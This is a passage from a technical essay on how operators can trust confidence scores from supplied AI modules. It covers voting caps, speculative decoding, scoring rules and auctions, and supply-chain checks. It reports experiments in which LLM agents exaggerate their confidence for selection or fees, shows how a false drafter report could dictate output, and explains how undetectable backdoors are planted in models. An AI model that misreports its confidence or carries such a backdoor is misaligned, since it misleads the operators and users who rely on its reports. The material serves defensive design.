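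In a vote weighted by log-odds, the operator can cap the agents' reported confidences before converting them into weights. With a cap of 0.9, no agent has a weight above 2.197. Six agents that each report 0.6 have a combined weight of 2.433, so they outvote an agent that falsely reports 0.99. Without the cap, twelve such agents would be needed to outvote it.

The cap, like adding up the confidences, makes the system less accurate when a high confidence is genuine. An operator should therefore set the cap near the highest confidence it has reason to believe, for example based on the agents' past results.

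A cap on each agent also does not limit a supplier that runs several. Two agents at the cap have a combined weight of 4.394, and it takes eleven honest agents at 0.6 to outvote them. The operator would do better to cap the total weight of each supplier's agents, which requires knowing which supplier runs each agent.

None of these rules works for modules that measure different things, such as the robot planner's, where one module must be able to overrule the others.

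### How many dishonest modules a rule can withstand

Every rule of this kind needs a limit on the number of dishonest modules. Suppose three modules report 100 and two report 2, so the median is 100. Either group could be the honest one, so no rule can find the right answer from the reports alone. The operator has to know something else, such as that at most two of the five are dishonest.

The requirement is stricter when the modules must agree by exchanging messages. In their 1982 work on the Byzantine generals problem, Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed that, without signed messages, honest participants can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of all participants are liars. Zheng and colleagues give the same limit as f < n/3, where f is the number of faulty participants and n is the total. Four participants can therefore tolerate one liar, and seven can tolerate two.

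The smallest impossible case has three participants. Suppose A tells B to accept a result, and C tells B that A said to reject it. B can't tell whether A gave two different instructions or C is misquoting A. If A had to sign its messages, C couldn't forge a contradictory one, so if B saw both instructions with A's signature, it would know that A had lied.

When an operator collects all the reports itself, no module can give conflicting reports to different recipients, so the median needs only an honest majority. The stricter bound matters for networks such as those in Lee and colleagues' experiments, where an agent can send different answers to different neighbours.

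Those experiments had three unreliable agents out of seven, more than the bound allows, and Zheng and colleagues had six. Neither result contradicts the theorem, which is about procedures that must make the honest participants agree whatever the liars do, even if the participants know only what they hear from each other. Language-model agents can often work out the answer independently, and the experiments tested only a few kinds of bad behaviour.

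Choosing F is difficult. If F is too low, some dishonest answers pass the filter, and if it is too high, the operator discards good information. With seven reports and F set to 3, a trimmed mean keeps only the middle one. In Lee and colleagues' tests, F always equalled the true number of weak and dishonest agents combined, so the results don't show what happens when the designer guesses wrong. A higher F also requires a denser network, in which each agent reads and scores more answers. A fully connected network of seven agents supports an F of at most 3.

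An operator can easily underestimate the number of dishonest modules, because several may come from one supplier under different names or build on the same compromised base model. They would then all fail together, so an assumption that "at most two of seven" are dishonest would be wrong.

### Speculative decoding and the drafter's probability

Speculative decoding shows what a system gains and loses by ignoring a report. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and a large target model checks them all in a single pass instead of generating them one by one. *Speculative Decoding via Exponential Races* (Kobus and Gündüz, 2025) puts the usual speed-up at two to three times. The standard check uses the probabilities the drafter reports, so a false score can do harm even though the target model checks every token.

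Let p be the target model's probability for a drafted token, and q the draft model's. The system accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the target model gives a higher probability than the draft model does, in proportion to each token's p − q. *Not-a-Bandit* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem that, under this rule, the output has exactly the target model's distribution with any draft model. The proof assumes that q is the probability with which the draft model actually picked the token.

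Suppose the next token is either "yes" or "no". The target model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the draft model picks "yes" 90% of the time. If the draft model reports that 90% accurately, the system accepts a drafted "yes" with probability 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and always accepts a drafted "no". It replaces every rejected "yes" with "no". "Yes" therefore appears in 0.9 × (0.5/0.9) = 50% of outputs, which matches the target model, and the system accepts 60% of the drafts.

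Now suppose the drafter still picks "yes" 90% of the time but reports probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. Both ratios are 1, so the system accepts every token, and 90% of the outputs are "yes". The target model checks every token but has no influence on the result. An operator who judges drafters by their acceptance rate would conclude that this one is perfect.

The simplest remedy is to ignore the report and set q to 1, as if the drafter had been certain of every token it drafted. The system then accepts a drafted token with probability p. If it rejects the token, it chooses among the others in proportion to the target model's probabilities. Each token is therefore output with exactly the probability the target model gives it, whatever the drafter proposes. In the example, a drafted "yes" and a drafted "no" each have a 50% chance of acceptance, so half of the outputs are "yes" again.

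| Rule and report | Share of drafts accepted | Share of "yes" in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, honest report (0.9, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Standard rule, false report (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Every draft treated as certain, no report | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared random numbers, no report | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Here, ignoring the report lowers the acceptance rate only from 0.6 to 0.5, but the loss can be much larger. If both models assigned a probability of 0.1 to each of the same ten tokens, the standard rule would accept every draft, while the rule without a report would accept one in ten. The system would then lose most of the intended speedup.

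Two other methods avoid much of this loss. EAGLE, which Liu and colleagues describe as the most widely deployed family of draft models, proposes several of the drafter's most likely tokens at each position. The target model accepts the draft if its own choice is among them. The drafter's ranking determines which tokens it proposes, but the check does not use its numerical probabilities. In the yes-or-no example, if the drafter proposed both tokens, the target would always accept one of them, and the output would still be correct.

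The other method uses shared random numbers, much as Token-DiFR does. In *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024), both models use the same random number u, between 0 and 1, for each possible token. For every token, each model divides −ln(u) by the probability it assigns to that token, then picks the token with the smallest result. Suppose u is 0.5 for "yes" and 0.6 for "no". The target model assigns each token a probability of 0.5, so it gets 1.39 and 1.02 and picks "no". The draft model assigns 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no", so it gets 0.77 and 5.11 and picks "yes". Because the picks differ, the system rejects the draft token and outputs "no".

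The output depends only on the target model and the random numbers, so the drafter can try to guess it but can't change it. Daliri and colleagues' formula gives an acceptance rate of 0.6 for the example, the same as with an honest report. In general the rate can be lower than the standard method's, but it came close in their experiments on text. Kobus and Gündüz found that a decoder based on the same principle matched the performance of leading methods. *List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025) extends the approach to several drafts at once. The operator has to choose the random numbers itself, because a drafter that chose them could lead the target model to a particular token.

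### When the draft model runs somewhere else

False probabilities are a risk when another party runs the draft model, for example on a phone or a local server, while the target model runs in a data centre. An operator that runs both models doesn't have this problem. *Speculation at a Distance* (2026) explains that the draft model can send only its tokens if the target model always takes its most likely token. If the target model picks tokens at random, the standard check also needs the draft model's probabilities.

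Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *AsymSpec* that sending a probability for every word in the vocabulary takes about one megabyte for only four drafted tokens. Their system uploads just each token and the drafter's probability for it. If a dishonest supplier ran the drafter in such a system, it could report a probability of one in a billion for any token it liked. The acceptance rule would accept the token as long as the target model gave it at least that probability, so the supplier could dictate almost the entire text. The reported number wouldn't have to belong to a set of probabilities that add up to one, because the data centre never sees the others during acceptance.

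Some systems check the drafter's tokens only when its confidence is low. *HyCo* (2026) describes Synera, which keeps high-confidence tokens on the device and sends the rest to the server. *Edge-Cloud Collaborative Speech Emotion Captioning via Token-Level Speculative Decoding in Audio-Language Models* (2026) presents a system that calls its cloud model only when the drafter's uncertainty is high. The cloud model then judges the tokens by its own probabilities, so the drafter can't influence the result of a check. However, tokens with high reported confidence skip the check, even if the report is wrong. An operator that doesn't trust the drafter could also check a random share of these tokens.

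A bad drafter can still waste time even if the check ignores its probabilities. *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes how an outsider can cause this with prompts that make the draft model propose tokens the target model keeps rejecting. The output is still correct, but the system does extra work. An operator with several draft models can switch to a better one. Liu and colleagues show how to estimate every drafter's acceptance rate from text the target model has already checked, without running the target model again.

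### The price of independent scoring

In speculative decoding, checking takes little time because the target model can process many tokens at once. Self-Anchored Consensus needs much more computation. With n agents and T rounds, it makes n(1 + 2T) calls to a language model, because each agent answers once and then scores and revises in every round. Seven agents and six rounds require 91 calls, compared with seven if each agent answered once and the operator took a vote. Each agent scores all its neighbours' answers in one call, so a denser network makes the calls longer but doesn't add any.

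The judge also makes mistakes. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give low scores to correct answers, discard them and keep its own wrong answer. Their results suggest that weak judges often fail to recognise good answers. In the fully connected network on the 100 MATH problems, the weak agents' accuracy rose only from 26% to 34%, although each could read the answers of four strong agents that were right about 80% of the time. With the self-reported method, the weak agents improved from 23% to 49% despite the dishonest agent, while the strong agents fell from 81% to 50%. Reported confidence carries useful information, and a system that ignores it to avoid false reports also loses that information.

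A supplier can no longer raise its module's score by reporting a higher number, but it can still try to influence the judge by training the module to write convincing answers. The operator is safer if the judge tests the answer, for example by running a program or checking a calculation, rather than relying on how it reads.

Many tasks have no easy check of this kind. Lee and colleagues limited their study to questions with objectively verifiable answers, and their agents judge an answer by solving the problem again. This can't work if no available judge can solve the problem, and operators often buy a specialised module because nothing else they have can solve it. To score the obstacle module's energies independently, the robot planner would need a second obstacle detector. An operator can sometimes limit what the system may do instead of scoring its outputs. In one portfolio-managing agent,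 such limits held when its modules were attacked. A planner could likewise keep the robot at walking speed near people, whatever energy the obstacle module reports.

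## Fourth view: make honest reporting pay

Strategic reports are the hardest case for the other three views. Proofs and reruns can't expose them, and independent scoring helps only if the operator has a judge that can assess the task. The operator wants to know the agent's own estimate, which nobody outside the agent can inspect. On the fourth view, the operator can set payments so that the agent earns the most, on average, by reporting the estimate it holds. The operator only has to find out later whether the answer was right. It doesn't need the weights or a second model, or to work out which suppliers are dishonest.

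The payments also address the incentive to exaggerate. In Prakash's simulation, the models that overstated their quality got all the work and were never penalized for poor results.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule sets a payment based on the reported probability and the actual outcome. The rule is proper if an expert can't expect to earn more by reporting anything other than its true estimate (Boutilier, 2011, *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*). It is strictly proper if the expert would expect to earn less from any other report.

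The best-known example is the Brier score. In one common version, an agent that reports a probability r receives 1 − (r − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an agent thinks its answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Report | Payment if right | Payment if wrong | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **0.6** | **0.84** | **0.64** | **0.76** |
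| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Each report amounts to choosing a bet, and an agent whose true estimate is 0.6 expects the highest payment from the bet for 0.6. A false report lowers the expected payment by the square of the gap between the report and the true estimate, so if this agent reports 0.9, its expected payment falls by 0.3², or 0.09.

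Some rewards for accuracy don't encourage honest reporting. If the operator paid 1 minus the absolute difference between r and y, the same agent would expect 0.52 for reporting 0.6 and 0.60 for reporting 1.0, so it should always claim certainty.

### When the report also decides who gets the work

A proper score makes honesty the best choice only if the agent has no other interest in the report. In Boutilier's example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast probability of rain is too high, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. A forecaster related to the hall's owner may gain more from overstating the chance of rain than he loses in accuracy payments.

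Composed systems often create the same conflict, because the operator uses the reports to select agents. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out when an agent gains by exaggerating. Suppose an agent would miss the cutoff with an honest report but pass it by adding d to its confidence. Selection is worth b to the agent, and the operator penalizes it by its Brier score times a weight η. Exaggerating increases the penalty by ηd² on average, so the agent gains whenever b is greater than ηd².

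With a benefit of 0.05 and a weight of 1, an agent gains from any exaggeration below about 0.22 that gets it past the cutoff. For example, an agent with an estimate of 0.6 that faces a rival at 0.7 can report 0.71, lose 0.012 in its score and gain 0.05.

Raising the weight narrows the range in which an agent gains by exaggerating, but never eliminates it. A weight of 5 removes the gain from exaggerations above 0.1, and removing it for those above 0.01 requires a weight of 500. An agent close enough to the cutoff still gains at any weight, because it gets the full benefit once its reported score crosses the cutoff, while the penalty for a tiny misstatement is almost zero.

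### Cancelling the benefit or moving the cutoff

Boutilier proposes cancelling the agent's interest in the decision. If being selected is worth 0.05 to an agent, the operator deducts 0.05 from its reward when it is selected. The agent then gains nothing from being selected. Only its proper score still depends on its report, so honesty is again its best choice. The operator must know how much the decision is worth to the agent. Boutilier shows that without this knowledge, the operator generally can't ensure honest reports and can only limit how far they deviate from the truth.

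Those limits can be loose. With a weight of 1, if the operator underestimates the benefit by 0.01, a module can gain by exaggerating its score by up to 0.1, since 0.1² is 0.01.

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) proposes leaving the incentive to exaggerate in place and raising the cutoff to allow for it. Suppose the operator wants to approve agents with at least a 70% chance of success, and approval is again worth 0.05. An agent at exactly 0.70 can exaggerate by up to 0.224 before the penalty exceeds the value of approval, so the operator sets the cutoff at 0.924. An agent at 0.75 gains by reporting 0.924, because it loses only 0.03 by exaggerating. An agent at 0.65 would lose 0.075, which is more than approval is worth, so it does not report 0.924. The operator therefore approves exactly the agents it wants, even though many of the reports are false.

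The cutoff doesn't have to be abrupt. In this example, the chance of approval could rise steadily from 0 at a report of about 0.81 to 1 at 0.924. With a more gradual rise, some agents below 0.70 would gain by exaggerating for a partial chance of approval.

The method stops working when approval is worth too much. An agent with an estimate of 0.70 can lose at most 0.09 by exaggerating, because it can't report more than 1.0. If approval were worth 0.10, even some agents below 0.70 would gain by claiming certainty, and no cutoff could separate them from agents above it. The method also distorts the reports. Every agent with an estimate between 0.70 and 0.924 reports 0.924, so the operator can't use these reports to weight votes.

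### The Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism

Zhou and colleagues build on Boutilier's remedy. In their Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism, several agents compete for a few places, and the agents with the highest reported confidence win. The payment to each agent has four parts:

1. **Cancelling the selection benefit.** The operator deducts whatever the agent gains from being selected, as Boutilier proposed.
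2. **Charging for the loss imposed on others.** The operator works out how much reported value the other agents would have contributed without this agent, and charges for the difference. With a single place worth 1, an agent that displaces a rival reporting 0.7 pays 0.7. An agent that misses out pays nothing. Economists call this a pivot charge.
3. **Auditing outcomes at random.** The operator checks a random share of the answers, including those it didn't select. If a selected agent's answer is right, the agent receives the value of its place. The operator divides every payment that depends on an audit by the chance of the audit, so with a 30% chance it pays about 3.3 times as much when an audit takes place. The expected payment is the same as if it checked everything.
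4. **Adding a proper score.** The audited agent also receives a Brier score for its reported confidence.

The pivot charge and the payment for a right answer make an agent bear the consequences of taking a better candidate's place. The proper score is still needed because many different reports lead to the same selection. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, without the proper score, an agent whose estimate is 0.165 would earn the same for any report from 0.01 to 0.36.

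The table uses the earlier example of an agent with an estimate of 0.6 and a rival at 0.7. Only one place is available, worth 1 to the operator and 0.05 to the agent, and the score has a weight of 1.

| Payment rule | Expected total for reporting 0.60 | Expected total for reporting 0.71 | Gain from exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | 0.760 | 0.798 | +0.038 |
| Brier score with the benefit cancelled | 0.760 | 0.748 | −0.012 |
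| Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism | 0.760 | 0.648 | −0.112 |

Under the full mechanism, the exaggerating agent expects 0.6 for a right answer but pays 0.7 for displacing its rival, so it loses another 0.1. Honesty is the best choice under both compensated rules, but the loss from exaggerating is about nine times as large under the full mechanism.

The random audits make payments erratic. When Zhou and colleagues lowered the chance of an audit to 10%, the variance of the payments rose to 15 times its level under full auditing in one set of tasks and 30 times in another. With six agents, more than half the rounds had no audit. The proof of honesty assumes that agents care only about their average payment, which is more plausible for a large supplier with thousands of requests a day than for a small one.

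### What the agents did

Zhou and colleagues tested six agents on 200 web searches, each with places for two agents. The agents ran on two small Qwen3 models and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent first prepared its answer and stated a confidence, then restated its confidence under different payment rules. "Crossed the cutoff" in the table is the share of agents below the cutoff that reported a high enough confidence to pass it. "Ideal selection" is how often the system chose the same agents, in the same order, as it would have using their original confidences.

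| Payment rule | Payoff calculations supplied | Average change in confidence, up or down | Crossed the cutoff | Ideal selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, simply asked again | No | 0.185 | 0% | – |
| Benefit from selection only | No | 0.387 | 95.8% | – |
| Brier score added | No | 0.225 | 51.6% | – |
| Brier score added | Yes | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0.0% |
| Brier score with the benefit cancelled | Yes | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
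| Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism | Yes | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

When agents stood to gain only from being selected, they raised their confidence by an average of 0.218 compared with being asked again without any incentive. Adding a Brier score reduced the rise to 0.070, but half of the eligible agents still crossed the cutoff. This was a severe test for the plain score because selection was worth 1 and the score's weight was also 1. Almost any exaggeration that passed the cutoff therefore increased an agent's payoff, and the agents that stayed below it received less than they could have.

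The calculations showed each agent its expected earnings from every permitted report, without marking the best one. Under the plain score, agents with this information crossed the cutoff more often than agents without it. Under the two compensated rules, nearly all of them stayed honest. Agents therefore follow an incentive more closely when they understand it, whether it favors honest or dishonest reports, so more capable agents may exploit a badly designed payment rule more fully.

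The comparison between the two compensated rules is less clear. The new mechanism had slightly fewer crossings, but the simpler rule matched the ideal selection more often. Agents also chose the most profitable report more often under the simpler rule (93.7% against 86.7%). Zhou and colleagues didn't test either rule without the calculations, so the results don't show that agents would report honestly if the operator only described the payments.

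The new mechanism has a clearer advantage when payoffs are miscalculated. In simulations where software chose each agent's report, both rules gave perfect results as long as the software calculated the payoffs exactly. When Zhou and colleagues added small errors, the selection changed in 18.6% of cases under the simpler rule, compared with 11.2% under the new one. The simpler rule needed a score weight of about 8 to match the new one, which would make the score payments eight times as large.

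They also tried misjudging the selection benefit by 5%. The simpler rule then produced the ideal selection about 15% of the time, and the new mechanism 46.5%. The example with one place shows why the simpler rule did worse. If the operator fails to cancel 0.05 of the benefit, an agent can profit under the simpler rule when it is up to 0.22 below its rival, but under the new mechanism it has to be within about 0.05. The new mechanism's rate still fell steeply from 100%, and any operator could easily make an error of this size.

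Better calibration doesn't solve this problem. In the simulations, DeepSeek's original confidences were by far the most accurate, yet its reports under a plain Brier score were the most distorted. They changed by an average of 0.668, compared with about 0.2 for the Qwen3 models. Zhou and colleagues caution that this larger change partly reflects how far DeepSeek's estimates were from the cutoff, and doesn't mean that DeepSeek is more inclined to exaggerate.

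### Auctions for routing

A router can apply the same principle by auctioning each task to suppliers. In *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026), each supplier reports its cost and the probability that the operator will accept its answer. The operator multiplies the probability by the task's value, subtracts the cost, and picks the supplier with the highest result. If the operator accepts the answer, it pays the winner the task's value minus the runner-up's result. If it rejects the answer, the winner pays the operator the runner-up's result.

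Suppose a successful task is worth 1. Supplier A has a 90% chance of success and a cost of 0.20, for an expected net value of 0.70. Supplier B has a 60% chance and a cost of 0.05, for a net value of 0.55. If both are honest, A wins and expects a profit of 0.90 − 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.15. If B claims an 80% chance, its reported net value rises to 0.75 and it wins, but its expected profit is 0.60 − 0.70 − 0.05 = −0.15. Because the winner may owe money after a failure, Chen and colleagues suggest that suppliers deposit funds in advance.

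The auction gives suppliers a reason to report the combined result honestly, but not the probability itself. B could report a 65% chance and a cost of 0.10, and nothing would change. An operator who wants to use the probability elsewhere, for example to weight a vote, would still need a proper score.

The payment also depends on the operator's judgment of the answer, which can be wrong. If the judge accepts some wrong answers, an honest supplier's bid includes the chance that it will get one accepted. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss, which depends on the size of the judge's errors. They also show that the operator can't expect to lose money on the auction if its judge is strict enough on average. But a supplier that learns to write convincing wrong answers can earn more while still bidding as the rules intend.

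### The Confidence Game

Most users of AI agents pay a fee for each task and stop using an agent that lets them down, rather than running auctions or paying by accuracy score. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines whether reputation is enough to keep an agent honest.

In this game, a user has two tasks, one after the other, each worth 1 to her. She can do a task herself at a cost of 0.50, or pay an agent 0.10 and risk failure, so delegating makes sense only if the agent's chance of success is above 60%. That chance is 85% on easy tasks and 15% on hard ones. The agent knows whether a task is easy or hard, reports either 85% or 15%, and earns the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how often it gets easy tasks, and she learns from the result only if she delegates.

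Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting can't be a stable outcome when the report affects what the agent earns. If the user expected honesty, she would blame bad luck when a confident report was followed by a failure. False reports then wouldn't hurt the agent's reputation, so the agent would start making them. An agent that cares mostly about the current fee always reports high confidence, while one that cares more about the next fee still exaggerates, though perhaps only some of the time.

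They then put a language model, gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's role. The prompt included the model's true chance of success, so a false report couldn't be an honest mistake. Over about 4,000 reports, with different levels of user trust and different weights on the two fees, the model reported high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98.3% of easy ones. If half the tasks are easy, a user who receives a high report from this agent should expect success about 59.6% of the time, instead of the 85% that the report indicates. That is just below the success rate at which delegating makes sense, so the report is nearly useless to her.

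The prompt partly encouraged this behaviour by describing the model as a "strategic" agent whose report didn't have to match the truth. The rate ranged from 56% to 86% across five wordings of the prompt. The experiment therefore shows what one model does when assigned this role, but not how often agents exaggerate without such a prompt. However, any supplier could write a similar prompt, and users wouldn't see it.

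The exaggeration could also get worse as models improve. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model estimated the chance of delegation at only 68% on average. Arghal and colleagues found that this underestimate made the model exaggerate less than would have been profitable. Where the theory predicts a high report on every hard task, the model gave one on 72% of them.

A second experiment used real multiple-choice mathematics questions, so the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 0.096 higher than its accuracy. Inside the game, the gap doubled to 0.192. The difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 0.285 to 0.139, so the reports also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Answers with a stated confidence of 0.90 or more were right 86.8% of the time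 outside the game and 74.0% inside it.

Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who trusted the model's reports in the first experiment would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the model exaggerated, she could recover less than a third of that loss. She couldn't recover the rest because the model gave the same high report for easy and hard tasks, so no correction could separate them. This is an argument for paying for accuracy in advance instead of adjusting exaggerated reports afterwards, although the experiments didn't include such payments.

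### What the payments depend on

Payments work only if the operator can verify outcomes. In the scoring mechanism, this includes the outcomes of answers the operator rejected, since an agent could otherwise avoid a penalty by not being selected. The operator can check a rejected web search fairly easily, but for the robot planner it would have to find out whether a path the robot never took was really blocked. The module would also have to report a probability that the path is blocked, because the operator can't check an energy on an arbitrary scale against the outcome.

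The choice of what to audit can change what agents report, so the mechanism requires the operator to make that choice without regard to the reports.

The operator must also know everything an agent gains from being selected. The operator can easily cancel the fee, but a supplier may also value the data it collects, the publicity, or the chance of later contracts. Cooperation between agents creates another hidden benefit, which Zhou and colleagues say their mechanism doesn't address. Suppose one supplier runs two agents with estimates of 0.9 and 0.7, and the next best agent reports 0.3. If there is one place, worth 1, the winner pays 0.7 for displacing its partner. If the partner reports 0.3 instead, the charge falls by 0.4 while the partner's expected score falls by only 0.16, so the supplier gains 0.24 by underreporting.

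Finally, agents have to respond to payment. In the doctoral thesis that also estimated the overhead of proving non-linear steps, Guo argues that language models may not respond as the theory requires. Pivot charges rely on each agent having one stable set of preferences, but a language model's preferences can change with its prompt. Guo proves that for any payment scheme of this type, some prompt makes honest reporting the worse choice. The proof doesn't show that such prompts are common. The payments may also still work through a supplier that receives the money, because it has a reason to choose prompts that earn more, even if the model has no stable interest in being paid.

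A saboteur with outside motives fails both of these last conditions. Suppose a supplier wants to steer one decision, and success is worth 100 to it. The operator doesn't know about this benefit and can't cancel it. If one place is worth 1 and the score weight is 1, a supplier that reports complete certainty in an answer it knows is wrong loses at most 2 on average, up to 1 for displacing a better agent and 1 in its score. It would still send the false report, because this loss is small compared with the 100 it could gain.

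## Whether a correctly computed score from a supplied module is truthful

A supplier with a lot at stake can set the module's weights so that the agreed model always produces a misleading score, without having to falsify the report. A proof or a rerun would confirm that the model computed the score correctly, even though the score doesn't mean what the operator takes it to mean.

Supporters of the first view can reply that an independent evaluator can test the committed model in advance. This works well for ordinary requests. If the evaluator checks 1,000 randomly chosen requests and finds no false scores, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such requests get one. But 0.3% of a million requests is 3,000, and a supplier who can choose which requests get false scores may need only one. The dispute is over whether the module's origin, or an inspection of its weights, can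 rule out the false scores that testing could miss.

### What signatures, hashes and component lists establish

The best case for supply-chain checks comes from ordinary software. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) sets a high standard. Anyone who accepts a file should be able to verify that it is what its producer claims, without trusting the producer or the services that stored and delivered it. Ordinary software can meet this standard through reproducible builds, in which an outsider compiles the published source code in the same environment and should get an identical file. If the two files have different hashes, someone has tampered with one of them.

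For a model, the same kinds of evidence establish less.

| Evidence | What the operator learns | What a dishonest supplier can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | This is exactly the file that the supplier published or the evaluator tested | Publish a file with a backdoor |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key approved the file, and nobody has changed it since | Sign a file with a backdoor |
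| Model card | What the supplier states about training data, test results and intended uses | Leave out or invent facts |
| Component list | Which base model, datasets and software the supplier says it used | Omit a component |
| Signed production record | Who claims to have carried out each step, and on which inputs | Falsify a step before signing |

These checks still prevent attacks and mistakes. In February 2024, researchers found about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. Checking a file's hash protects an operator from receiving a different version from the one they approved. It also shows whether the file in use is the one that was tested for calibration, since a supplier may compress a model after the test without changing its name.

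Component lists could help with modules that work only in certain combinations. A LoRA adapter, a small add-on trained for one base model, behaves unpredictably on any other. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no dependency specification records such pairings, so an operator can update the base model without any warning that the adapter's confidences are no longer reliable. They propose a file that pins every part of a composed system to an exact version and lists which parts belong together.

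Such lists would be long. Cesarano and Monperrus examined a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building AI systems and found that it depended on 11,508 software packages. Early in 2026, attackers used one compromised dependency to publish a malicious release of LiteLLM, a widely used package. An attacker who controls a build system can attach a valid signature to such a release, because the signature shows only that the legitimate system produced it.

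### Why outsiders can't rebuild a model and compare hashes

Cesarano and Monperrus describe training as inherently non-reproducible. The rounding differences between two honest runs of a finished model also occur during training, where they compound over millions of steps. As a result, two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines end with different weights.

Suppose an attacker takes over an honest supplier's training machines and produces a model with a backdoor. The model arrives with a complete and validly signed production record. An auditor who repeats the training on clean machines gets a different hash, but that would happen even if the original run had been honest. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA and in-toto, two systems for recording how software was produced, only shift the operator's trust from the file to whoever signed the record.

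"Inherently" is too strong, however. Engineers can make training repeatable if they plan for it:

- *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports that repeated training of small medical models on the same hardware gave identical hashes. A custom routine for one operation added about 1% to the training time, compared with 20% to 30% for the software's general deterministic setting.
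- *Verde* (2025) presents a library that fixes the order of floating-point operations, so that different types of GPU give the same results.
- *OPEN-1B* (2026) goes furthest. It documents a pretraining run of which anyone can audit any step, on Nvidia GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple chips.

None of this helps with a model whose supplier trained it in the usual way. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest splitting the production of such a model into steps. An outsider can repeat the deterministic steps, such as preparing the data and compressing the finished model, and compare hashes. Only the training step would need another kind of evidence, such as hardware attestation or a test of whether the result falls within the normal range for that procedure.

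An exact repeat also requires the training data, which FlexOlmo's contributors keep private. Even an exact repeat would reproduce any trick the supplier had hidden in the starting conditions.

### The 2022 theorem on undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model's maker can plant a backdoor through the starting conditions of training alone. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on held-back applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change a few digits of any application so that the model approves it. The company can sell this service to applicants.

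In the formal definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains a model and produces a key. The second uses the key to turn any input into a very similar one that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, so an "undetectable" backdoor could still be detectable by an impractically long search.

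How much this guarantees depends on what the tester can see. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs, like an operator using a remote service. A white-box tester has all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues give a construction for each kind of tester.

The black-box construction works with any model, assuming only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The supplier adds a small component to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature on that message, then checks the signature. On ordinary inputs the signature is invalid and the model behaves normally. If the signature is valid, the component sets the output to whatever the supplier wants. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model differs from the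 original. This is true even for someone who has the weights, although they may notice the signature checker.

The white-box construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can inspect the network's numbers. It applies to a simple type of network called random Fourier features, whose answer is the sign of a weighted sum of cosines. The training procedure picks the numbers inside the cosines at random and then learns only the weights of the sum. A dishonest supplier follows this procedure exactly on the agreed data, but draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution. Adding the secret key to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn. A half-turn reverses a cosine's sign (for example, cos(36°) is 0.81 and cos(216°) is −0.81), so every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer. An efficient test that could recognise the altered numbers would also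 solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers.

Both constructions would also work on scores. In the first, the hidden component could return a confidence of 0.99 instead of a loan approval. In the second, an operator who used the weighted sum as a score would get about −2.5 instead of 2.5. A proof of inference would certify either score.

To use the backdoor, however, someone has to get the altered input into the system. A loan applicant can do this easily, but the supplier of the robot planner's obstacle module would have to alter what the robot's sensors record, or supply another module that feeds data to the obstacle module. An operator can reduce the risk by controlling who writes a module's inputs, but this doesn't protect against a supplier who favours inputs that occur naturally. A later paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser,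 Shafer and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a tax authority whose fraud detector clears everyone on a secret list, without their having to change anything.

### Why a proof of training isn't enough

Requiring proof that the supplier trained the model as agreed does not rule out the white-box construction, because the supplier did run the agreed procedure on the agreed data. The supplier can even reveal its random numbers, since no efficient test can tell them from honestly generated ones.

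Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to close this gap. The operator can choose the random numbers itself, the supplier can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them together, which works if at least one server is honest. The first is simple when training is repeatable, because the operator can pick a seed and use a standard generator to produce every random number from it. Combined with an auditable run like the one in *OPEN-1B*, this would prevent a supplier from tampering with the random numbers.

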